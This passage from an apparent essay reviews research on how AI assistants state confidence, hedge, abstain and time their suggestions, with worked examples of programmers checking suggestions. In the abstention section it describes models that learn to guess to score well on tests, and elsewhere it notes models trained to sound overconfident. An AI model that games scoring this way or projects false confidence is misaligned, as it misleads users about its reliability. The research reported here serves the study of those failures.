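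Inviting criticism from the start may help. Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues, in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, asked 52 groups of women in California for ways to reduce traffic congestion. Groups told to debate and criticise each other's ideas produced more ideas than groups with no special instructions. They did not produce significantly more than groups told to avoid criticism, as in ordinary brainstorming, but criticism evidently did not stop people from producing ideas. People might treat an AI's suggestions in the same way if the assistant asked them to find the faults.

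Whether a wrong suggestion helps also depends on whether people can test it and keep the parts that work. In *HALO*, Jeon, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied medicinal chemists, who often start from imperfect AI suggestions. An AI may propose a molecule that dissolves better than the original but is more toxic to the liver. Chemists compare many such molecules, identify which fragments cause each improvement, and combine fragments from several of them into a new candidate.

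The HALO system supports this process by grouping the AI's molecules by which properties improve and which get worse. Ten chemists tried it alongside a simpler system that used the same AI model, and they rated the molecules they designed with HALO as better and more varied. After a moment of insight, they relied much less on the AI and did more editing by hand. The study did not compare flawed suggestions with good ones, so it can't show that the flaws themselves helped.

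The coffee-cup students could also spot the flaws, because the instructions ruled out straws and mouthpieces, but many copied these features anyway. HALO's chemists could see which properties of each molecule had got worse and keep changing it until it met their targets. A test that people apply to their own design may protect them from fixation better than a rule they read before they start.

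## How an AI should state its confidence

David loses time with his assistant because he can't tell which of its suggestions are worth checking. Only one in ten is right, so labeling every one "10% likely" would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help him choose among them.

Now suppose the assistant labels a fifth of its suggestions "40%" and the rest "2.5%", and both labels are accurate, so the average is still 10%. The table shows what David would gain or lose on 100 suggestions, using the same values as before.

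| Label | Suggestions | Right | Result of checking them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 8 | +484 minutes |
| 2.5% | 80 | 2 | −704 minutes |
| Both | 100 | 10 | −220 minutes |

If he checks only the 20 suggestions with the higher label, he misses two of the ten right ones, but his average result improves from a loss of 2.2 minutes per suggestion to a gain of 4.8 minutes.

That improvement comes from discrimination. Calibration matters for deciding whether to check at all. Suppose the assistant labelled the same two groups "95%" and "80%". David could still do well by checking only the first group. But both figures are above 56%, the point at which checking stops being worthwhile for him, so if he believed the labels, he would accept everything unchecked and lose 26 minutes per suggestion.

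Users can sometimes correct for poor calibration. If David keeps a record and finds that suggestions labeled "95%" are right 40% of the time, he can read the label as 40%. But if right and wrong suggestions get the same labels, his record won't help him choose between them.

### A real case of one in ten

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Before attempting them, the model gave a probability of success for each. The researchers later removed 13 that had already been solved or had faulty statements. The model settled nine of the other 87, or 10.3%, compared with its average forecast of 61.7%.

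| Forecast | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

The model's forecasts were far too high, but they ranked the conjectures usefully (an AUC of 0.71). The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. If these had been suggestions for David, he would have lost 165 minutes by checking all 87 and gained 165 by checking only the top 17.

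The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, would not have shown this. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The model scored 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by rating everything at 50%. Rating everything at 10% would have scored best, at 0.09, but would have given no help in choosing. Dividing every forecast by six would have lowered the average forecast to the true rate and kept the ranking.

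Nine successes are too few to measure the ranking precisely, and some were linked problems solved by the same argument. The model also kept only conjectures it rated at 50% or more, so we can't tell how well it would have ranked less promising ones. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for a full proof. The conjecture it rated at 90% reduced to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

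A model's stated confidence may be less reliable before it attempts a question than after. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the two and found that confidence stated after answering was generally better, though not by much for factual recall. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, the AUC rose from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.79. An assistant should therefore work out a suggestion before stating its confidence in it.

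### How well current models judge themselves

The gap between confidence and accuracy depends heavily on the model and the task. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three students' handwritten exam answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest student had written the most formal answer, and several models usually attributed it to an adult. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models questions about a set of invented financial documents. The table compares some of the results.

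| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial documents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 83% |
| Financial documents | Claude Fable 5 | 92% | 89% |
| Matching writers | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% |
| Matching writers | Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% |
| Matching writers | Grok 4.5 | 73% | 35% |
| Matching writers | DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 23% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was almost exactly right on one task and 15 points too high on the other, so good calibration in one kind of work may not carry over to another. In the matching task, the most confident of these four models performed worst. Within five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher when the answer was wrong.

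On the financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90% or above. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to make the evidence harder to find, the model gave five answers a lower confidence, and only one of the five was right. A drop in confidence may be worth noticing when a model nearly always reports high confidence, although five answers are very little evidence.

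Both studies are small. Lee used three texts, chosen because they would mislead anyone who judged age by formality. Sánchez asked 41 questions three times each and later found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong, which would make the models look more overconfident than they were.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 somewhat older models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed every time and stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that. The best two scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105).

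ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. But the two models in question had the same Brier score to three decimal places, and the score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The wide spread between models is better evidence that developers can do something about the problem. Within each family, the larger models generally scored better.

### When a calibrated label misleads

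Even a calibrated confidence label that discriminates well can mislead a sensible person, because people combine it with what they already think. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that this can happen to someone who is rational in the sense that greater confidence in a suggestion, whether their own or the AI's, never makes them less willing to accept it.

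Suppose an AI assistant reads an error log and suggests causes of faults to a programmer. The programmer sees the same log but also knows what colleagues changed last week. The assistant labels 100 suggestions "20%" and another 100 "60%", and 20 of the first 100 and 60 of the second are correct. The table divides the suggestions by what the programmer thought of them before seeing the label.

| Assistant's label | Programmer's own view | Suggestions | Right |
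|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Doubtful | 90 | 12 (13%) |
| 20% | Promising | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| 60% | Doubtful | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| 60% | Promising | 90 | 58 (64%) |

Among the suggestions the programmer finds promising, those with the lower confidence label are right more often. This is because when the log contains little evidence, the programmer finds a suggestion promising only if last week's changes point strongly to it. When the log contains a lot of evidence, the programmer's optimism mostly comes from the same log the assistant read, so it adds little new evidence.

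If a suggestion is worth accepting only when it is at least 70% likely to be right, the programmer should accept only the ten in the second row. But nobody would guess this from the labels, because anyone who accepts a promising suggestion labelled "20%" will also accept a promising one labelled "60%".

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call confidence "human-aligned" if, whenever the user and the AI are both at least as confident in one case as in another, that case is at least as likely to be right. In the example, the worst violation is 16 percentage points, the drop from 80% to 64%. They prove that when violations are small, a user can do almost as well as possible by simply trusting higher confidence more.

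The assistant could achieve this by calibrating its labels separately for each level of the user's own confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The four groups in the table would then get labels of 13%, 80%, 20% and 64%. Before labelling a suggestion, the assistant would have to know how confident the user was, and it would need enough past cases at each level to work out the percentages.

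In existing data from 471 people on four tasks, participants became more confident when the AI was more confident, whatever they had thought at first. They outperformed the AI alone on only one task, recognising cities from photographs, where the AI's confidence was almost perfectly aligned with theirs. The four tasks can differ in many other ways, so this only weakly supports the theory.

### The card game

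The same two researchers then ran an experiment with 703 people, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025). Participants played 24 rounds of a card game. In each round, they saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. They then saw an AI's estimate of the chance of red and could change their guess. Each point was worth 12 pence.

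In three of the groups, the AI's estimates were perfectly calibrated, and the researchers varied the alignment by controlling which cards the players saw. In the worst-aligned group, players tended to see too few red cards when the pile had more than the AI's estimate implied, and too many when it had fewer.

When players' first guess was not the best available, those in the two better-aligned groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often. This is a large effect, but these players had also seen different cards, so alignment may not explain all of it.

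A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because its cards were chosen in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's estimates to suit players' own confidence, using data from 302 of the 703 participants. Recalibration reduced the largest violation from 20 percentage points to 12. Players made the best final choice about 2 percentage points more often, but the evidence for any improvement was weak among those who had started with a poor guess. Misalignment seems to be a real problem, but recalibrating the AI's estimates has so far solved only a little of it.

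### Hedging the right suggestions

Most assistants express doubt in words, if at all. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes pieces for an AI to find and place. The person can see the finished pattern but not the pieces, so an instruction such as "place the pink spiral" may fit more than one piece.

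The researchers showed 210 people recordings of this game and asked what they would do after each of the AI's moves. The AI had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time. Five groups saw the same moves with different information:

- the AI's original message, which often just repeated the instruction
- the same message with a precise description of the piece
- the description, plus an expression of doubt on about half of the wrong moves
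- the description, plus doubt wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high
- the original message and a view of the board.

| | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Description | 79% | 57% |
| Description, doubt on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, doubt chosen by the AI's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| View of the board | 65% | 30% |

People who saw only the original message couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. With a description to compare with the instruction, they accepted far fewer wrong moves without rejecting more right ones. Well-placed expressions of doubt helped further, and people who received them did about as well as those who could see the board.

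But the researchers had used the correct answers to decide where to express doubt, which no real assistant can do. When they placed the hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty, the benefit mostly disappeared. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong, but about 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have worked almost as well. Acceptance of right moves dropped from 87% to 49% when they were hedged.

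The researchers got the AI's uncertainty by asking the model, GPT-4.1, how likely each piece was to be the right one. Over the full set of recorded games, its average confidence of 55% was close to its accuracy of 53%. On the moves used in this experiment, however, its confidence distinguished right moves from wrong ones no better than chance, so its good average calibration didn't help the researchers decide which moves to hedge.

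These people judged recordings rather than playing, so they might have behaved differently in a live game. Accepting suggestions this often would also waste time if the hit rate were lower. If David accepted suggestions at the rates in the table, he would lose about 20 minutes per suggestion with the original message, about 12 with either the AI's own hedges or the description alone, and about 6 with well-placed doubt, not counting the time spent checking.

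### Numbers, shading and words

Displaying confidence can make people's decisions worse when the AI is weak. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*) asked 135 people to identify objects in distorted images with help from an AI. The AI was worse than people at the task, about as good, or better. Some people saw only the AI's top answer. Others saw all the possible answers shaded green, with darker green for higher confidence.

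With the best AI, the shading raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%. With the worst, it lowered them by 23%, and people changed their answers more often. The worst AI was also the worst calibrated, so its shading may have misled people. But the shading also showed them several answers instead of one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing more options from the effect of seeing the AI's confidence.

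Even an informative confidence label can fail to improve decisions if people are weak on the same cases as the AI. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted more of an AI's confident recommendations and fewer of its unconfident ones. Their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence was low. A low-confidence label encourages people to rely on their own judgment, which is useful only if their judgment is better than the AI's on those cases.

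Graded warnings may work when they are based on something more reliable than the AI's self-assessment. In the trial of AI-trained doctors described earlier, the traffic-light ratings came from other models, and the doctors who saw them did better. Those doctors also saw the AI's benchmark accuracy, so the improvement can't be attributed to the ratings alone.

First-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", makes people accept fewer answers, as Kim and colleagues found in a 2024 experiment cited by Poelitz and colleagues. When an assistant is usually wrong, expressing the same doubt about every suggestion can help, because most of the suggestions people then turn down are wrong. Explanations that make every suggestion more persuasive do harm because they have the opposite effect. But uniform doubt helps only by making people stricter, while telling them how often the assistant is right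 would let them decide how strict to be.

### Whether a model's words mean anything

A hedge can guide people only if the model uses it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's real confidence in a statement by asking the question many times and counting how often the other answers contradicted it. They then checked how confident the models were when they used each phrase, such as "I think" or "it is likely".

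A model's confidence phrases meant roughly the same thing within one kind of task but shifted between tasks. Someone who learned what the phrases meant on one set of questions and applied those meanings to another would be off by an average of 12 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. For most models, the ranking of phrases was fairly consistent across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged statements. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings on different tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when the researchers left out unhedged statements. Users can probably learn more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it uses.

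Models also have trouble putting a known probability into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine mostly small models simulated predictions and asked them to choose among seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same prediction, but often didn't choose phrases that matched the order of the probabilities. They did even worse at describing how firm an estimate was, such as whether a 35% chance was based on a little data or a lot. Giving them the key figures directly did not solve the problem.

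If an assistant already has a reliable number, it should show that number instead of having a model put it into words. But asking a model to invent a number can make it wrongly certain more often. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, short stories such as one about a pencil that is in a red, white or blue box but not the white one. If asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should answer that it might be. The model was wrongly certain in 14% of such cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its certainty from 1 to 5.

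The researchers then amplified 20 of the model's features that were linked to uncertainty. This corrected 32 of 34 errors in confidence stated in words, but only one of 241 errors in confidence stated as a number. They tested only one small model and counted every rating below 5 as uncertain. Still, the experiment shows that a model's numerical confidence may not be a more precise version of the confidence it states in words.

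### How overconfidence gets found out

People who can't judge an answer often go by how confident it sounds. In the puzzle study, people who saw the AI's original messages rated how confident it sounded at 86 out of 100. They rated each move's chance of being right at 78 out of 100 on average, but only 36% of the moves were right. Developers may encourage this confident tone without meaning to. Poelitz and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues' argument that training models on human ratings can teach them to sound sure, because it penalises expressions of uncertainty.

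Rechkemmer and Yin found in 2022 that a model's stated confidence affected whether people believed its predictions were right. But the accuracy people observed had a stronger effect than stated confidence on whether they followed those predictions.

Users can detect overconfidence more easily when an assistant states a number than when it only sounds sure, because a number gives them a definite claim to test. Suppose an assistant with a hit rate of 10% says each time that it is 62% sure, the average forecast for the open conjectures. Its first five suggestions have a 59% chance of all being wrong, but that chance would be less than 1% if the 62% figure were accurate. A user who sees five failures in a row therefore has good reason to stop believing the figure.

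How much trust an assistant loses by being overconfident depends on feedback. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who never learned the right answers did not become warier of an adviser that was always wrong. An overconfident assistant may therefore lose little trust in work where users don't see its errors, which is also where they most need it to state its confidence accurately.

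Showing confidence numbers can also do harm. The forecasts for the open conjectures were six times too high on average, but a user who discarded them would lose a useful ranking. An assistant that ranks well but is poorly calibrated might do better to show only an order, such as "check this one first", until it has enough results to give well-calibrated probabilities.

### One suggestion worded three ways

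People who know that an AI answer may be wrong still have to work out what to check. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *U-Lens*, a system that picks out specific doubtful points in a long AI answer, explains why each is doubtful, ranks them and suggests what to do about them. Eighteen people used both this system and a simpler version that only marked confidence. With the full system, they checked answers more efficiently, divided their effort better and found the work less demanding. The study was small, and it doesn't show which of the system's many parts helped.

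An assistant could tell David about a possible cause of a crash in at least three ways:

- **Bare assertion:** "The program crashes because the database connection times out."
- **Blanket disclaimer:** "The program crashes because the database connection times out. AI can make mistakes, so check important information."
- **Specific doubt with a quick test:** "The database connection may be timing out. I haven't seen the server log, so it could also be a memory problem. Search the log for 'timeout' just before the crash. If it isn't there, this explanation is probably wrong. About 40% of the suggestions I mark this way are right."

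The table shows which features of these messages researchers have tested.

| Feature | Tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No doubt expressed | Yes | People accepted 78% of wrong puzzle moves |
| General warning | Yes | Medical students took an AI's advice about as often as without it |
| Precise description of the suggestion | Yes | Acceptance of wrong moves fell from 78% to 57% |
| Doubt about this suggestion in particular | Yes | Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36% with ideal placement, but the AI's own placement brought no clear benefit |
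| Reason for the doubt and a next step | Only as part of U-Lens | People checked more efficiently |
| Past hit rate | Partly | Telling people an AI's overall hit rate made them switch less often to a weak AI's answers |
| Quick test | Not on its own | Suggestions seemed to help more when people could check them easily |

None of these experiments tested the third message as a whole. The quick test may be its most valuable part, because David can run it even if the 40% is badly wrong. Each result would also help him judge how much to trust a 40% label next time.

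## When an AI should speak and when its suggestion should appear

An assistant that can tell which of its suggestions are doubtful can abstain, meaning it gives no suggestion in a particular case. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple rule for when to abstain.

### The answering threshold

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", and takes away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A model that has a probability q of being right can expect:

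expected score = q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only when q is greater than t, so the model should answer if its confidence exceeds t and otherwise output "I don't know".

When t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper lists the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 80% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 points, but at 70% the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points, so the model should stay silent.

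Most tests don't deduct points for wrong answers, which is the same as setting t to zero. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores 0.05 points on average, while giving no answer scores zero. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. On an ordinary test, the first scores 60 and the second scores 64. With t at 0.75, each wrong answer loses three points. The first model still scores 60, but the second has 36 wrong answers and scores 64 − 108 = −44.

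Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who tune their models to do well on ordinary tests are teaching them to guess. They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the main tests and stating in each question's instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. A single model can then adapt to each threshold and do well on all the tests. If the threshold is secret, a model that rarely guesses will do better on some tests and one that guesses often will do better on others.

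### A threshold for each user

The same rule gives the break-even hit rates worked out earlier for the two programmers. Clara gains an average of 77 minutes by checking a right suggestion and loses 5 by checking a wrong one, so her penalty is 5/77 of her reward and t is 6.1%. David gains the same amount from a right suggestion but loses 11 minutes on a wrong one, so his t is 12.5%. For someone who accepts everything without checking, t is about 29%.

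An assistant with a threshold of 75% would hide almost every suggestion that Clara and David could use. The better people are at rejecting bad suggestions, the more freely an assistant should offer suggestions. But the threshold applies to each suggestion, so the assistant needs a confidence score that separates good suggestions from bad ones.

### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of 3,000 factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gave, divided by the total number of questions it answered wrongly, answered partially or declined to answer. The table shows some rates from late 2026.

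| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The GPT-6.2 Astra figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from an October article by the same firm, and the other two come from its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

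A model can have a high guessing rate even when few of its answers are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model was wrong on about 12% of questions and gave no full answer on about 9%. Its guessing rate would then be about 57% (12 out of 21), although only about 13% of its full answers (12 out of 91) would be wrong.

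The gap between 4% and 59% suggests that developers have a lot of control over how much their models guess. It also suggests that ordinary tests only partly explain the guessing, since all these developers compete on much the same tests. A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, because a model that never answered would score 0%.

Scoring rules that reward silence can also penalize a model for learning. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on these questions makes up 10% of the firm's overall index, and avoiding guesses makes up another 5%. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to a further 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined. Its guessing rate, the share of its failures that are wrong answers rather than declined questions, would rise from 57% (12 out of 21) to 60% (12 out of 20). The index would fall slightly,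 even though the model knew more and made no new mistakes. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer avoids this problem.

### How people react to silence

An assistant's silence can also change how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people each made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and several bad ones. People chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their minds. They never learned whether they had been right.

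One group got advice on every decision. For the other group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of decisions three through six. On the last two decisions, the AI advised both groups, always recommending a good option that the person had not picked. The table shows how often people switched to it.

| Self-rated financial expertise | Advice every time | Selective advice |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% of participants | 38.2% | 53.3% |
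| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Participants with higher and lower self-rated expertise reacted differently, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016). Taken alone, the drop among those with lower self-rated expertise could be due to chance. Participants' actual accuracy made no clear difference to how they reacted.

A real assistant would stay silent when its confidence was low, so its remaining advice would be better, and people might accept more of it for that reason. Wolczynski and colleagues ruled out this explanation by randomly choosing which decisions came without advice and giving only sound advice on the rest. They could then measure how people reacted to selective advice, separately from any improvement in its quality.

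The randomized design can't separate the effect of the AI's silence from the effect of the researchers' explanation, because people in the selective group had read that the AI would speak when its input was likely to help. But the explanation alone seems to have had little effect, since self-rated experts in both groups accepted advice at similar rates before the first silence.

Withholding some advice mostly prevented a decline in how often people accepted it. Among self-rated experts whose first choice was bad, acceptance fell from 56.7% early in the session to 41.4% later in the group with constant advice, but rose from 60.6% to 67.2% in the group with selective advice.

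Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental burden. People who are confident in their own judgment have to weigh each recommendation against it, which tires them, as frequent alerts tire doctors. People who feel less expert find the decision itself hard, so withholding advice doesn't make their work easier. The self-rated experts did report less burden with selective advice (2.1 on a five-point scale, versus 2.6), while the others reported 2.8 either way.

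But burden probably explains only a small part of the result. The researchers estimate that it accounts for 2.3 of the 15.1 percentage points by which acceptance rose among self-rated experts. Their analysis found almost no other effect of selective advice, but it assumed that any such effect was the same for everyone, so it can't rule out a separate effect on self-rated experts. People also rated the burden only after they had made all their decisions.

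Greater acceptance was good in this experiment because the advice was never bad. If an assistant is usually wrong, greater acceptance would do harm, for the same reason that persuasive explanations do. Such an assistant should therefore withhold suggestions mainly to filter out bad ones.

### Finding more problems or inventing more

Developers of an AI that reviews work have to decide how many possible problems it should report. OpenAI faced this choice with CriticGPT, a 2024 model trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024), people deliberately inserted bugs into the code so that the researchers knew what there was to find. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that did not exist.

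The researchers could adjust this balance by generating many critiques of the same code and selecting one using a score that included a bonus for each problem raised. With a larger bonus, the selected critiques caught more real bugs but also included more invented ones. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

The best setting depends on how well the user can check the reports. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 100 possible problems and ranks them by confidence. Ten of the top 20 are real, as are six of the next 30 and two of the last 50. The table shows how many minutes Clara and David would gain by checking everything the reviewer reported, using the same values as before.

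| Problems reported | Real | Hit rate | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 10 | 50% | +720 | +660 |
| Top 50 | 16 | 32% | +1,062 | +858 |
| All 100 | 18 | 18% | +976 | +484 |

Both do best with 50 reports. The last 50 have a hit rate of only 4%, and checking them takes David more than six hours. The average hit rate for all 100 is still 18%, which is above both of their break-even points, so the average doesn't show that the last 50 aren't worth checking. A developer should look at the hit rate of the extra suggestions instead.

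Later reviewers can also invent problems, particularly when they cannot stay silent. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had GPT-4.1 suggest eight revisions to each of about 200 student proposals, including one meant to fix a real problem with the writing. In one of the 19 sets of suggestions they checked, the supposed problem was not in the draft. A reviewer may also exaggerate a real problem, as the scanner did when it labelled ordinary bugs in curl as vulnerabilities.

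### Learning when to show a code suggestion

A coding assistant that completes a programmer's lines makes this decision many times an hour. It can learn from the programmer's own behaviour, since each accepted or rejected suggestion leaves a record. Mozannar and colleagues, in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, developed a method of this kind using data from GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant:

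1. A model learns from past records to predict whether a programmer will accept a suggestion.
2. The system compares the time the suggestion is likely to save with the time the programmer would spend reading it.
3. If the suggestion isn't worth the time, the system hides it.

The system can sometimes make this decision before it generates the suggestion, which also reduces waiting time. In records from 535 programmers, the method would have hidden a significant fraction of the suggestions they had rejected. This test replayed old data, so it doesn't show that programmers would have worked faster.

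Mozannar and colleagues also warn that a system that tries to maximise acceptance can show worse suggestions. People often accept bad suggestions, so acceptance is an unreliable measure of quality. Of 100 suggestions with a hit rate of 10%, David accepts 26, and 18 of those are wrong, so a system trained on his choices would mostly learn which wrong suggestions he accepts. Clara accepts about 12, of which eight are right, so her record is a much better guide. A record of which code programmers kept after testing it might be better still.

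The system also gets no feedback on the suggestions it hides, just as Clara learns nothing about an assistant she has stopped checking. It can use the same remedy by showing a small random sample of the suggestions it would normally hide.

### Before or after the person's own answer

When an assistant offers a suggestion, it can do so at once or wait until the person has an answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who had to record their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They did not take longer overall.

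This extra resistance should help when the assistant is usually wrong, but could do as much harm as good when the assistant is accurate. If answering first made David 10 percentage points less likely to accept each suggestion, right or wrong, then out of every 100 suggestions he would miss one more right one but accept nine fewer wrong ones.

Waiting also lets the assistant drop suggestions that the person no longer needs. The German safety net described earlier works this way.

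Waiting makes an assistant less useful when its main job is to show people where to look. A reader who must search a long story for a detail before getting a hint has already done the work the hint would have saved. In such cases, the assistant could give the location early and hold back its conclusion.

### Asking for a reason

Another way to slow people down is to make them explain their decisions. Tao and colleagues tested this in a university data science course. Students wrote a short proposal for analysing educational data and then got eight suggestions for revising it. Four were sound. The other four recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fake references, an irrelevant source of data, an illogical reading of the results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

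One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The students who had to give reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions and no fewer sound ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates widened from 16 percentage points to 45, so the students became better at telling good suggestions from bad and were not simply stricter. Acceptance fell for all four kinds of flaw. (The difference in how many students accepted everything could be chance.)

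The students' reasons were often poor. Those who accepted flawed suggestions wrote things like "worth adding", or cited a general principle, such as that more evidence is always better. Some who rejected them wrote only that the change wasn't necessary. Students were best at spotting the illogical reading of results, which they could do without knowing anything about the sources.

It is therefore unclear why the requirement worked. Students had to give a reason for rejecting a suggestion as well as for accepting one, so the extra effort of accepting can't fully explain it. Perhaps having to write anything made them read each suggestion more carefully.

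Among students who didn't accept everything, the requirement raised the median time spent deciding on all eight suggestions from about two minutes to about five. The average student accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion, so avoiding each one took roughly three extra minutes. That is worthwhile if the flaw is a fabricated reference in a research proposal, but not if it is a misplaced comma.

Half of the suggestions in this study were sound. If only 10% were, then with Clara and David's values for right and wrong suggestions, people who accepted suggestions at these rates would lose 15.3 minutes per suggestion without reasons and 6.2 minutes with reasons, not counting time spent deciding. Reasons would remove more than half the loss, but these students would still do better to ignore such an assistant.

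### Pauses and assistance that adapts to trust

An assistant can also make people wait before they decide. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether pauses work better if they appear only when someone trusts the AI too much. People answered 30 science questions with an AI's help, found out after each one whether they and the AI had been right, and rated their trust in the AI out of 10. In a related task, doctors diagnosed fictional patients.

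Trust made a large difference to whether the doctors accepted the AI's diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

In the science task, some people had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer whenever their trust was above 8. This pause gave them time to consider the answer, and it reduced over-reliance and made their decisions more accurate. Other people saw a message that the AI was thinking for 10 seconds before its answer appeared, whenever their trust was below 5. This only delayed the answer and did not help.

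Srinivasan and Thomason also varied the AI's explanations according to the person's trust, giving reasons its answer might be right when trust was low and reasons it might be wrong when trust was high. In a test with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, this raised people's accuracy at moments of very low or very high trust from 58.4% to 67.8%, counting only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Always giving supporting explanations worked less well and made the doctors less accurate. In the main experiments, people also had to wait 15 seconds when they got a supporting explanation, so some of the benefit may have come from the wait.

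Most of these experiments used a simulated AI that was right between 64% and 71% of the time. An assistant that is usually wrong deserves low trust, and if it argued harder whenever trust fell, it would persuade people to accept more bad suggestions. It would do better to aim for the level of trust its hit rate justifies. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing people's trust with the assistant's actual reliability.

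Measuring how much someone trusts an assistant is also hard. In these experiments, people reported their trust after every question, which few would put up with at work. The best method tried for estimating trust from the history of each session produced estimates that had a correlation of only about 0.5 with what people reported.

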